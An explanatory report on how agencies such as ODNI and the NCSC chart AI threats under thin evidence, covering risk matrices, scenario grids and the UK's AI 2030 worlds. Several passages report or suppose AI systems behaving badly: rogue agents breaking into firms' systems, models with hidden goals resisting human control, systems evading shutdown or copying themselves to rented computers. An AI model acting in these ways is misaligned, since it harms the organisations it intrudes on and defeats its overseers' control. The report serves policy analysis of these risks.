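# How defence and intelligence agencies chart AI threats when evidence is thin

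## What AI threat scenario charts are and who makes them

Defence and intelligence agencies write threat assessments to tell ministers, commanders and sometimes the public who might do harm, by what means and how soon. These assessments now regularly cover artificial intelligence, both as a tool for attackers and as a technology that rival states are competing to build. Analysts often set out their judgements in a compact form, such as a table, matrix, scale, list of warning signs or set of imagined futures. In this report, "threat scenario chart" means any of these, though no agency uses it as an official term.

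Analysts of AI threats have no record comparable to the decades of claims that insurers use to price burglary cover. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in its latest reporting year, 80 of them nationally significant, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK. AI's contribution to those attacks is much harder to count. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave that warning in November 2026, although experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Officials pointed instead to the number of software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing. Horne may well prove right, since attackers can use the same tools to find flaws. But his warning, like most AI threat charts, is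 a projection from what the tools can do.

### Threat, risk, scenario and forecast

Analysts commonly break a threat into capability (being able to do harm), intent (wanting to) and opportunity (being able to reach the target). Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, described an example in her March 2026 Senate testimony, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In August 2025, cyber actors used an AI tool to steal data and extort government bodies, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Their capability was the tool and their own skill, their intent was presumably to make money, and their opportunity was whatever weakness let them into each network. If a hospital fixes that weakness, the same gang with the same tool poses much less of a threat to it.

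AI need not change capability, intent and opportunity all at once. In its latest assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It therefore expects capability to grow while intent stays roughly constant. The NCSC covered opportunity in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), where it judged that building AI systems into power, water and other essential services almost certainly gives attackers more places to get in.

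The definition does not fit well when there is no human attacker. Gabbard also told the Senate that people must stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". An AI system that acts outside its instructions has capability and perhaps opportunity, but people disagree about whether "intent" is the right word for what drives it. Analysts can treat such a system as a hazard, like a dam that may burst, or as an actor in its own right, but if they do neither, they will leave it off the chart.

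Risk adds consequences to threat. At its simplest, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose an extortion attack on a hospital group has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year and would cost £20 million, while an attack on the power grid has a 0.1 per cent chance and would cost £2 billion. Both have an expected loss of £2 million, though a minister would probably not treat them alike. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a longer formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which "threat" is the chance that someone tries, "vulnerability" the chance that the attempt succeeds and "consequence" the loss if it does. AI could raise threat and vulnerability without changing consequence.

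A scenario describes a possible course of events. In one example, a criminal group rents an AI tool, the tool finds a flaw in software that many hospitals buy from one supplier, the group locks the records of thirty hospitals in a night, and ambulances divert for a week. The scenario is meant to make a health ministry ask what it would do on the second day, and its writer does not claim that it is the most likely course. Detail makes a story easier to believe, but each added step can only lower its probability. If each of the four steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 6 per cent.

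A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a defined date. According to techUK's account of the NCSC's review, AI-powered malware (malicious software) will likely feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This forecast has an event, a date and a likelihood, so somebody can check it later.

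Likelihood wording can easily change or disappear when a forecast is retold. Martin quotes the NCSC's phrase about AI-powered malware as "highly likely", a higher band than "likely" on the NCSC's scale. In the headline of the NCSC's press notice *Cyber chief* (2026), the UK is "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, with no likelihood word.

Some judgements combine a scenario with a forecast. In May 2025 the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or stayed as they were. The assumption is a small scenario and the rest is a forecast made within it, so repeating the forecast without the assumption changes its meaning.

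### Four forms of chart

The hospital example can go into each of the common forms. All the entries below are invented.

A grid of attacker types against activities is the natural chart for showing who gains most from AI. Analysts fill each cell with the uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what that attacker could do without it.

| | Writing convincing scam emails to staff | Finding unknown flaws in hospital software |
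|---|---|---|
| State agency | Little | Large |
| Organised criminals | Some | Some |
| Novice hacker | Large | Almost none |

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, uses a table of this kind. The table separates types of attacker instead of treating "the AI threat" as one thing. But a cell marked "large" doesn't show how likely an attack is, because a state agency may gain a great deal from AI and have no interest in attacking hospitals. The rows list only kinds of people, so the table doesn't cover Gabbard's autonomous machines.

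The second table is a risk matrix, which places events by bands of likelihood and impact.

| | Limited harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | AI-written scam emails reach hospital staff | | |
| **Possible** | | One hospital group loses its records for a week | |
| **Very unlikely** | | | Attackers disable hospitals across the country in winter |

The best-known public example in Britain is the Cabinet Office's National Risk Register, in which officials place floods, pandemics and hostile attacks on one grid. This lets a minister with one budget compare very different risks. The drawback is that analysts must choose a likelihood band for events that have never happened.

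When even that choice would be guesswork, analysts can describe several futures without ranking them. In one future for 2030, hospitals use AI to repair their software faster than criminals can attack it. In another, only rich hospitals can do this, and criminals turn to the rest. In a third, a series of attacks forces hospitals back to paper. Planners look for measures that would help in all three, such as tested backups.

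The US intelligence agencies' long-standing public example of scenario work was *Global Trends*, a report published every four years. According to the National Intelligence Council page on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the report aims to avoid a specific prediction and help readers "prepare for an array of possible futures". In August 2025 ODNI announced that it was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report. In its fact sheet, ODNI described the group's original purpose as long-range forecasting, which is slightly different from describing futures without ranking them.

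ODNI complained that the group's 2025 draft broke professional standards to push a political agenda. But former officials told the *New York Times* that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's message on fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without the draft.

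The last form is a list of warning signs or thresholds. Analysts take a scenario and ask what they would see if it were starting to come true:

- criminal forums begin to sell an AI tool that breaks into networks without a skilled operator;
- the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack on it falls from days to hours;
- a supplier to many hospitals reports attempts on its software that move faster than a human team could.

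A sign becomes a threshold when someone attaches a decision to it. For instance, the health ministry might decide to disconnect old machines from the internet once the second item on the list is true. The list lets analysts be useful without giving a probability, since they only need to notice change. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes early warning and "indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities" as part of the job of intelligence, but the document's passage on AI contains no list of indicators.

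### The agencies and their products

In the United States, many bodies share the work. ODNI coordinates them, and its National Intelligence Council writes assessments for them all. Britain's main public author on AI and cyber attacks is the NCSC. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the NCSC as leading the country's defence against cyber threats. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, 2026). The last column of the table gives kinds of material rather than titles, because the titles of classified papers are often secret too.

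| Body | Its part in the work | One published product | What stays classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI and its National Intelligence Council | Coordinates 18 intelligence agencies; writes joint assessments | ODNI's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment | The full text of most joint estimates, and the evidence under the public summary |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Analyses foreign governments and groups, using human sources among others | *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of analytic methods | Nearly all its finished analysis |
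| National Security Agency (NSA) and its AI Security Center | Intercepts foreign communications; the centre advises on protecting AI systems | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance written with partner agencies | Intercepts, and reports on how foreign actors use AI |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Assesses foreign armed forces | Its 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment for Congress | Detailed estimates of foreign weapons and plans |
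| Defense Department planners (also the Department of War since 2025) | Turn assessments into forces, budgets and war plans | The public National Defense Strategy | Detailed planning scenarios and the war plans |
| Department of Homeland Security | Assesses threats inside the US for states, cities and infrastructure owners | Homeland Threat Assessment 2025 | Reporting on particular plots and sources |
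| NCSC | Assesses cyber threats to the UK and advises on defence | NCSC's May 2025 assessment of AI to 2027 | The secret intelligence behind each judgement |
| Cabinet Office | Coordinates national risk planning and supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers | National Risk Register | The National Security Risk Assessment and most committee papers |

Several of the American products have nothing to do with AI, or mention it only in passing. The CIA's manual, written more than a decade before today's AI models, explains how to write alternative futures and lists of indicators. An analyst might apply these methods to AI, but the manual doesn't include any analyst's conclusions about it.

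The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has also shrunk. It had about 2,000 employees at the start of Donald Trump's second term and little more than half that by July 2026, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 20 people had left its National Intelligence Council or lost their posts there, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

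Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, is reversing some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that he wants the office back in its traditional coordinating role. By November he was asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

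In October 2026 Trump also put Clayton in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force", and so of domestic technology and economic policy discussions, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, which implies a deadline in early February 2027. Clayton will therefore oversee the assessment of AI threats and help to make the policy based on it. Intelligence services usually try to keep those two tasks apart, so that nobody slants a judgement to suit a decision.

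### How much the public can see

The CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon publish very little of their AI scenario work. The tag "Frontier Models" on NSA's news page brings up two items. One, from September 2026, announces an advisory that Chinese companies are distilling American models, which means training their own systems on those models' outputs. The other, from June 2026, is a joint call to action by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neither is a set of scenarios. The advisory concerns conduct that the agencies say is already happening, and the call to action urges speed. The Pentagon publishes its strategy but not the detailed scenarios its planners test their forces against.

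Parts of joint American estimates sometimes become public. ODNI's archive of council publications includes the declassified key judgements, or headline conclusions, of a 2006 estimate on global terrorism and the unclassified key judgements of a 2007 estimate on Iraq. Readers who have only the key judgements cannot test how the agencies reached them.

The British record is fuller but presents the same difficulty. The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but it does not mark which of these supports which sentence. When it judges that attackers are "almost certainly" already using AI for reconnaissance, an outsider cannot tell whether the evidence is an intercepted message or a company's blog post. The NCSC also writes for the organisations whose defences it wants to improve, including small firms and sole traders. That may tilt its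 public texts towards threats these readers can act on, though it is no reason to think the judgements false.

A published chart is good evidence of what an agency was willing to say publicly on a given date, including its wording and any likelihood it gave. It is weaker evidence of what the agency believes, because officials choose what to release and may leave out anything that would expose a source. An agency's silence about an AI threat doesn't show how likely the threat is, since its analysts may have studied the matter and classified the result, or nobody may have asked them. A brief public passage also doesn't show that the classified work is detailed. The CIA and the Pentagon may hold detailed AI scenarios, and it would be surprising if they held none, but the public documents don't establish how good those scenarios are.

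Press reports fill some of the gap but have their own weaknesses. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) draws on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, most of whom readers cannot identify. Two US officials said the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council. A CIA spokeswoman said on the record that the agency "participates fully". In the version excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, one intelligence official said the CIA had resumed work on some assessments in recent months. These statements may all be accurate if "participates" can mean less than writing.

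Two former officials and a current one told the same reporters that some analysts now avoid conclusions that conflict with the White House's views, according to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. The officials did not name the topics, so the report is not evidence that analysts do this on AI.

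## Setting the question: which threat, from whom, over what period

Before analysts collect any evidence, somebody decides what the assessment is about, and that decision determines much of the answer. If a health minister asks whether criminals will use AI against hospitals this year, her analysts will study gangs and scam emails. If she asks whether someone could tamper with the hospitals' own diagnostic software, they will study suppliers and training data. If she asks whether an AI system might disrupt a hospital without anyone intending it, they will have to study the companies that build such systems, which they may have no authority to do. Three competent teams, each given one of these questions, could produce charts with almost no threats in common.

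### Whose conduct counts

Hostile use of AI is the most familiar subject. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a 154-page report on people who had misused them. According to Townhall's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Bombshell Report on How America's Enemies Are Using* (2026), an operator in Iran had Claude gather public data on US naval forces in the Persian Gulf and build "targeting handbooks" from it. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, was summarising a company's account of its own users, so outsiders can check little of this.

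Attacks on a country's own AI need separate study, because the AI is now the target. The US Department of Homeland Security included them in its Homeland Threat Assessment of October 2024, where it warned of people breaking AI's safety controls and poisoning the data it trains on. That summary comes from the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*

AI systems can also do harm without a human attacker. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), "rogue" agents built by four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) broke into the systems of hundreds of firms and public bodies in Australia and the US in 2026.

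The CIA and the NSA routinely collect intelligence on foreign actors such as the Iranian operator, but an American company held the evidence and decided when to publish it. The rogue agents were also the products of American companies. US rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect about "US persons", a category that includes most American companies, so a CIA analyst can't gather information on OpenAI as freely as on a Chinese laboratory.

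An agency therefore tends to report the part of a problem it is responsible for. AND Magazine's *The Coming AI Intelligence Explosion And Why You Are The Problem* quotes a passage, obtained by WIRED, from a report by the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. The bureau's analysts wrote that upheaval from AI over the next five years may fuel protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". The bureau exists to prevent political violence, so it was looking at people angry about AI. AND Magazine is a polemical newsletter quoting at second hand, and the bureau may have written about AI's other dangers elsewhere. But the passage shows how one office can treat AI as a cause of terrorism while another treats it as an economic opportunity.

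### How long, how bad, and assuming what

The period matters more for AI than for most threats because the technology changes quickly. Suppose an analyst thinks that a particular kind of AI accident has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening this year, and that the chance will double every year. Based on those same beliefs, she would report 0.5 per cent in a one-year assessment and about 28 per cent in a six-year assessment.

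A severity threshold can also remove threats from the list. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center studied how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about. They counted only incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they chose these figures because some laws on frontier AI use them. A ransomware attack that diverts ambulances for a week could fall below these thresholds and still be the worst event a health ministry faces that year.

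Casper's group also sorted the danger by type of AI model. They expect a very large attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs itself or an "open-weight" model, whose files anyone can download. A government reading a chart arranged this way will look first at how developers protect their models, but if the chart lists hostile countries instead, the government will probably think first about spies and sanctions.

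Finally, analysts have to hold some things fixed. In its assessments of AI and cyber attacks, the NCSC assumes that no breakthrough in AI occurs. Planners can also do this without noticing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had foreseen a pandemic, but they had not prepared for a disease that people could spread before or without showing symptoms, such as COVID-19.

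### The US assessment of 2026

Congress requires the American agencies to report every year on worldwide threats. ODNI states that the March 2026 edition covers the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", using information available on 14 March. The edition also includes cases where attention now may prevent a greater threat later.

The passage on AI takes up about a page of a 34-page document. It comes under "technological challenges", next to quantum computing, and is mostly about competition. ODNI describes China as the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030. It says China is spreading AI at home and abroad using a large talent pool, extensive datasets, state funding and foreign partnerships. ODNI also gives a paragraph to advanced chips, because only a few regions can design and make them.

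ODNI writes that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking", and calls this a significant shift in modern warfare. It doesn't name the conflicts or the armed forces. The same paragraph also covers weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and the use of AI to help intelligence analysts with very large datasets. A reader can't easily tell which of these ODNI regards as dangers and which as American advantages.

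Two sentences deal with human control. In one, ODNI calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, it writes that the listed military and intelligence uses carry risks, and that engineers must deal with the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys these systems broadly. Both sentences are advice and give no actor, event, date or likelihood, so nobody could check them later. The AI passage never uses the words "probably", "likely" or "almost certainly", although ODNI uses them freely elsewhere, for instance when it writes that Chinese officials "probably fear" that an American missile shield would make Washington readier to act against Beijing in a crisis.

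The ODNI document also leaves AI out of sections where readers might expect it. ODNI notes in the AI passage that the technology could influence cyber operations, but its cyber pages, which cover China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, do not mention AI. They also omit the AI-assisted extortion campaign of August 2025, which Gabbard told the Senate about on the day ODNI released the document. The pages on weapons of mass destruction list bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing as possible sources of new biological threats, but not AI.

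### What changed between editions

The agencies have kept the one-year focus but changed which threats they cover. ODNI used the same phrase in its February 2024 edition and added that the order of topics was not necessarily a ranking. That edition covered authoritarian governments using AI for fake content, surveillance and repression, and the possible development of new chemical weapons, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). At the 2024 Senate hearing, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine.

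The Homeland Threat Assessment followed in October 2024, and its five AI problems reflect its domestic readership:

- disinformation, deepfakes and election interference;
- cyber operations and financial crime;
- use by violent extremists, including for radicalisation;
- the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons;
- tampering with AI systems' safety controls and training data.

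In September 2026, Klippenstein still called this the department's most recent such assessment. If he is right, the department's main public account of AI threats inside the US was then almost two years old and predated the breaches of 2026.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment*, published in March 2025, has no chapter on AI. Its chapters cover drug traffickers and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so analysts had to discuss AI as something one of these actors was doing. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* quotes their judgment that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military likely planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate people online. On Russia, Defense One found a note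 on deepfakes and growing interest in using AI against drones. Gabbard's opening statement to the Senate that month, as published by ODNI, mentions AI once, in a list of industries in which China aims to compete.

In 2026 ODNI arranged much of the material by theme and gave AI its own heading. Defense One took this as a sign that the agencies now considered AI more important, and it may be one, since they chose the headings. The new layout also made room for a general statement about human control, because an edition arranged by hostile actor has no obvious place for a machine that acts without such an actor directing it.

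Disinformation, by contrast, lost prominence. Defense One found no meaningful mention in 2026, in the document or at the hearing, of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the advance of autocracy. Nothing suggests that the activity had stopped. The day before the hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, was still warning that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Defense One links the omission to the Trump administration's campaign against efforts to police misinformation, which is plausible, but it cites no official who gives that reason.

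The agencies had dropped a subject before. The 2025 edition was the first in more than a decade not to mention climate change, according to International Intrigue's *US sounds the alarm with intelligence warning*. Gabbard told Congress that environmental awareness was a given and that the report focused on direct threats. By her account, then, the agencies can leave out a subject because it falls outside the report's scope, even if they have not judged it to be less dangerous.

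### Whether silence is a judgement

Klippenstein draws the opposite lesson from the 2026 edition. Reading it when warnings of human extinction were prominent in the news, he counted three sentences on AI's dangers. Two are the sentences about human control, and the third is a remark that AI and quantum computing will significantly affect national security. "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising," he wrote. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. He concluded that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and that they are basically right. In his view, AI disinformation is old propaganda produced faster and in greater quantity, and worry about biological weapons goes back at least to the Clinton administration.

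His argument has some force because, as he says, spy agencies are prone to inflating threats. If an agency can gain money and attention by alarming Congress and still does not mention extinction, it may well not believe in that risk. The Department of Homeland Security also expressed a similar view in writing, describing AI as "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face".

But he undercounts. ODNI also writes that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks" for domestic and national security, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only enlarges old ones. It presents other powers' progress in AI as a challenge to American security advantages. Gabbard also warned the Senate about machines acting on their own against American interests, which goes further than anything in the written text.

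The main weakness in his inference is that the agencies know how to record a negative judgement. In the same document, they assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They could have written a similar sentence about AI systems escaping human control, but did not. As with any official silence, the reason may be secrecy or the limits of their job rather than a view that the danger is small.

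The one-year horizon only partly explains why ODNI says nothing about superintelligence. ODNI projects that the number of missiles able to reach the US will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also gives most of a page to quantum computers, including one powerful enough to break today's encryption, though no country has built such a machine and ODNI calls the timeframe unclear. It could have included a paragraph on superintelligence too, and the omission suggests that the agencies did not consider the subject as pressing, which is a point in Klippenstein's favour.

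Legal remit explains more, at least for AI that American companies build. ODNI covers events inside the US, such as fentanyl deaths and attacks by people who live there, but it generally ties them to a foreign supplier or ideology. The rogue agents of 2026 had no such tie. The agencies' silence in March gave little indication of the breaches these agents would commit by October. The companies disclosed the breaches well within the year that the March document covers, and describing them doesn't require the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

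Klippenstein also cites RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Its research carries more weight on this point because it addressed the question directly. RAND's researchers examined three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate). Klippenstein reports that each faces major physical and operational constraints. But he also quotes RAND's view that current or near-future AI can add "entropy and chaos" to existing problems without superintelligence, so a government that accepted both findings could still have a great deal to prepare for.

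### The entry rules of the UK's national risk assessment

Britain makes some of these choices by rule. According to Mengesha and colleagues, who work mainly at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, officials preparing the National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public register, leave out emerging risks more than two years ahead and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

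Such limits have an obvious purpose. Officials could imagine disasters without end, and ministers need a list short enough to use. With invented probabilities, the two rules would sort AI scenarios like this:

| Invented scenario | Yearly chance in the next two years | Yearly chance after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an AI tool to lock a hospital group's records | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | Enters |
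| A terrorist group gets enough help from AI to make a dangerous pathogen | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Enters |
| An AI model copies itself to rented computers and shuts down a payments system | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 | Stays out: too unlikely now, too far off later |
| An AI system far more capable than people escapes control | Practically none | 1 in 200 | Stays out: beyond the horizon |

The last two rows have the largest long-run probabilities of catastrophe, depending on how one compares a payments failure with a system out of control, but neither risk is reported to the minister. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2030 would have to leave it out of a 2026 assessment, however sure she was.

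Whether a scenario clears the likelihood floor also depends on which estimate officials use. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a scenario at 1 in 100, 1 in 200,000 and 1 in a million. If officials use the middle estimate, the scenario falls below the floor and is excluded. If they use the average, about 1 in 300, it is more than three hundred times above the floor. Disagreement this wide is plausible, since Mengesha and colleagues note that experts differ by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. They also point out that some forecasts now put AI risks well above the floor. For officials who trust those forecasts, the two-year horizon is the main reason for excluding AI scenarios.

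How officials divide up scenarios also affects which ones are included. A single entry for "AI system disables part of the power grid" with a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 would be likely enough to include. If officials split it into ten equally likely versions, each would have a chance of 1 in 200,000, and none would be included.

Mengesha and colleagues add a third difficulty. The British system treats AI as a "chronic driver", a slow pressure that makes other risks worse, and not as an acute risk that can strike on a particular day. Klippenstein attributes a similar view to the American agencies. This view suits AI-written scam emails, which make an existing crime more common, much better than it suits a model that copies itself to rented computers, which somebody would have to respond to that night.

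The same paper suggests asking what the government would do if such an event happened today, instead of when it might happen. Who would detect the copied model? Which department would take charge, and what legal power would let it order the computers shut down? Officials can answer these questions without a probability or a date, although they would still have to choose which of the many imaginable events to examine.

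## Choosing the scenarios

Analysts who cannot count past events need another way to choose which scenarios to write down. If they just list their worries, they will mostly repeat last year's headlines. American agencies therefore teach their analysts set procedures. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* justifies these procedures in its introduction by noting that foreign affairs are complex, information is incomplete and ambiguous, and the human mind has limits. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion volume, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), as a reference for its foundation courses. One well-known technique in the CIA manual, testing rival hypotheses against the evidence, helps little at this stage because there is hardly any evidence.

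### Crossing uncertain factors

A common method starts with a question and a date, such as how AI might threaten a country's electricity grid in 2030. The analysts list everything that could affect the answer and set aside what they feel sure of, such as that grid companies will still run some old equipment. From the rest they pick the two factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. They give each factor two opposite outcomes, combine them in a table with four boxes and write a short story for each box. Finally, they note an early sign for each story so that they can tell which one is becoming more likely.

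Here is an invented example, in which the factors are who controls the strongest AI and how rival powers get on.

| | Rival powers are on calm terms | Rival powers are close to war |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies control the strongest AI** | Criminals use stolen accounts to extort grid companies, until the AI companies cut them off | Two or three states with their own laboratories hide malware in the grid for wartime use |
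| **Anyone can download the strongest AI** | Many small gangs attack, and police forces work together to arrest them | States act through gangs, and nobody can prove who caused a blackout |

A minister reading this table will think about policing, sanctions and deterrence, because every box contains a human attacker. The analysts could instead keep the first factor and replace relations between states with the authority that grid companies give to AI.

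| | AI only advises engineers | AI operates the grid itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies control the strongest AI** | Engineers in several regions follow the same bad advice during a storm | One faulty update causes the same mistake in every region at once |
| **Anyone can download the strongest AI** | An attacker plants false data in a free model that small grid companies rely on | An AI agent keeps shutting down a substation, and no supplier exists to withdraw it |

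Only one of these boxes involves an attacker, and the minister will now think about testing and manual controls. Both tables address the same question about the same grid in the same year. The analysts can't calculate which pair of factors to use, so they have to defend their choice by argument.

A third factor would double the number of boxes to eight. Mengesha and colleagues use eight in their scheme. They take four classes of danger (concentration of power, loss of control, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks) and look for a scenario to fit every combination of three two-way factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. When several fit the same box, they take the most severe, so their collection deliberately leans towards catastrophe.

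### The UK's five worlds for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, has published two sets of AI scenarios made by combining uncertain factors. It developed the first in 2023 with more than 70 experts and released it in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The experts chose five factors: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would behave towards each other. Taking two extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations.

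The office then checked every outcome against every other and discarded inconsistent combinations. For example, a world in which AI outperforms all experts but hardly anyone uses it might fail this check. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

The second set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The office kept the method and most of the factors but separated the effect on jobs from the extent of use, making six factors in total. The office scores each world from 1 to 5 on each factor, relative to the present, so a 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than today's. These are the scores for four of the five worlds.

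| World | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The fifth world, Take-Off, ranks high on capability and job displacement and low on security, access and cooperation. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. They picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting human control, and by 2030 they have significant control over critical systems. The United States and China are racing, and neither puts safety first.

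For a threat analyst, the most useful comparison is between Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which have the same capability score. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with attackers, and AI agents surprise their operators mainly through mistakes like deleting emails. In Open Frontier, anyone can obtain models close to the best, AI runs cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. So the office's experts thought slower progress could still bring serious danger if access was wide and security weak. Within months of publication, the public learned that agents built by four American companies had broken into outside systems, so rogue agents may not need the wide access to models that Open Frontier assumes.

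The security factor combines whether AI stays under its operators' control with how well malicious people exploit it, so a world with well-controlled AI and very successful criminals could get the same middling score as one with poorly controlled AI and few criminals. The office describes the difference in the text of some worlds, but a planner who compares only the scores will miss it. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, and it admits this may be wrong.

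The office left UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against each one. It also declined to say how likely each scenario was. But one of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", which would make Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, one of the less likely scenarios. The office added Augmented Growth, the most optimistic of the five, partly to balance risks with opportunities, so the range of scenarios reflects that aim as well as expert uncertainty.

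Mengesha and colleagues compared their own scenarios with the five worlds and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of the worlds, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They also criticise the office for describing worlds without working out what a government would need to be able to do in them, a step defence planners routinely take.

### Working outwards from the present

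Some analysts prefer to start from what they expect, using a method called the cone of plausibility. They list the forces driving the subject and write down an assumption about each. For the electricity grid, they might assume that AI tools keep getting cheaper, that grid companies replace old equipment slowly and that AI companies keep blocking harmful requests. These assumptions lead to a baseline scenario, perhaps a steady rise in extortion attempts that mostly fail.

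Next, the analysts change one assumption at a time. For example, more attempts succeed if AI companies stop blocking harmful requests, and fewer succeed if grid companies replace their equipment quickly. Then they add a "wild card", an event that would change the whole outlook, such as the theft of a leading model's files. A drawing of these futures looks like a cone because the range of plausible outcomes widens with time.

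The method is quick, and it makes analysts write down assumptions they might otherwise miss. But it puts the baseline at the centre of the cone, where readers easily mistake it for a prediction. The wild card sits at the edge and may get only one sentence. Changing drivers one at a time also misses what happens when several change together. For example, a country close to war might relax its rules on AI just as its rivals step up their attacks.

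### Working backwards from an outcome

Analysts can also start with an outcome and work backwards. Suppose that half the country lost power for three days in March 2029 and that an AI agent caused it. The day before, the agent must have had access to the controls in several regions, and the engineers must have had no working manual override. For that to happen, the companies must have bought from the same supplier and stopped training staff on manual controls, perhaps in 2027. The analysts continue until they reach the present. If a link in the chain is impossible, they look for another route. If every link is possible, they have a list of things to watch, starting with those purchases.

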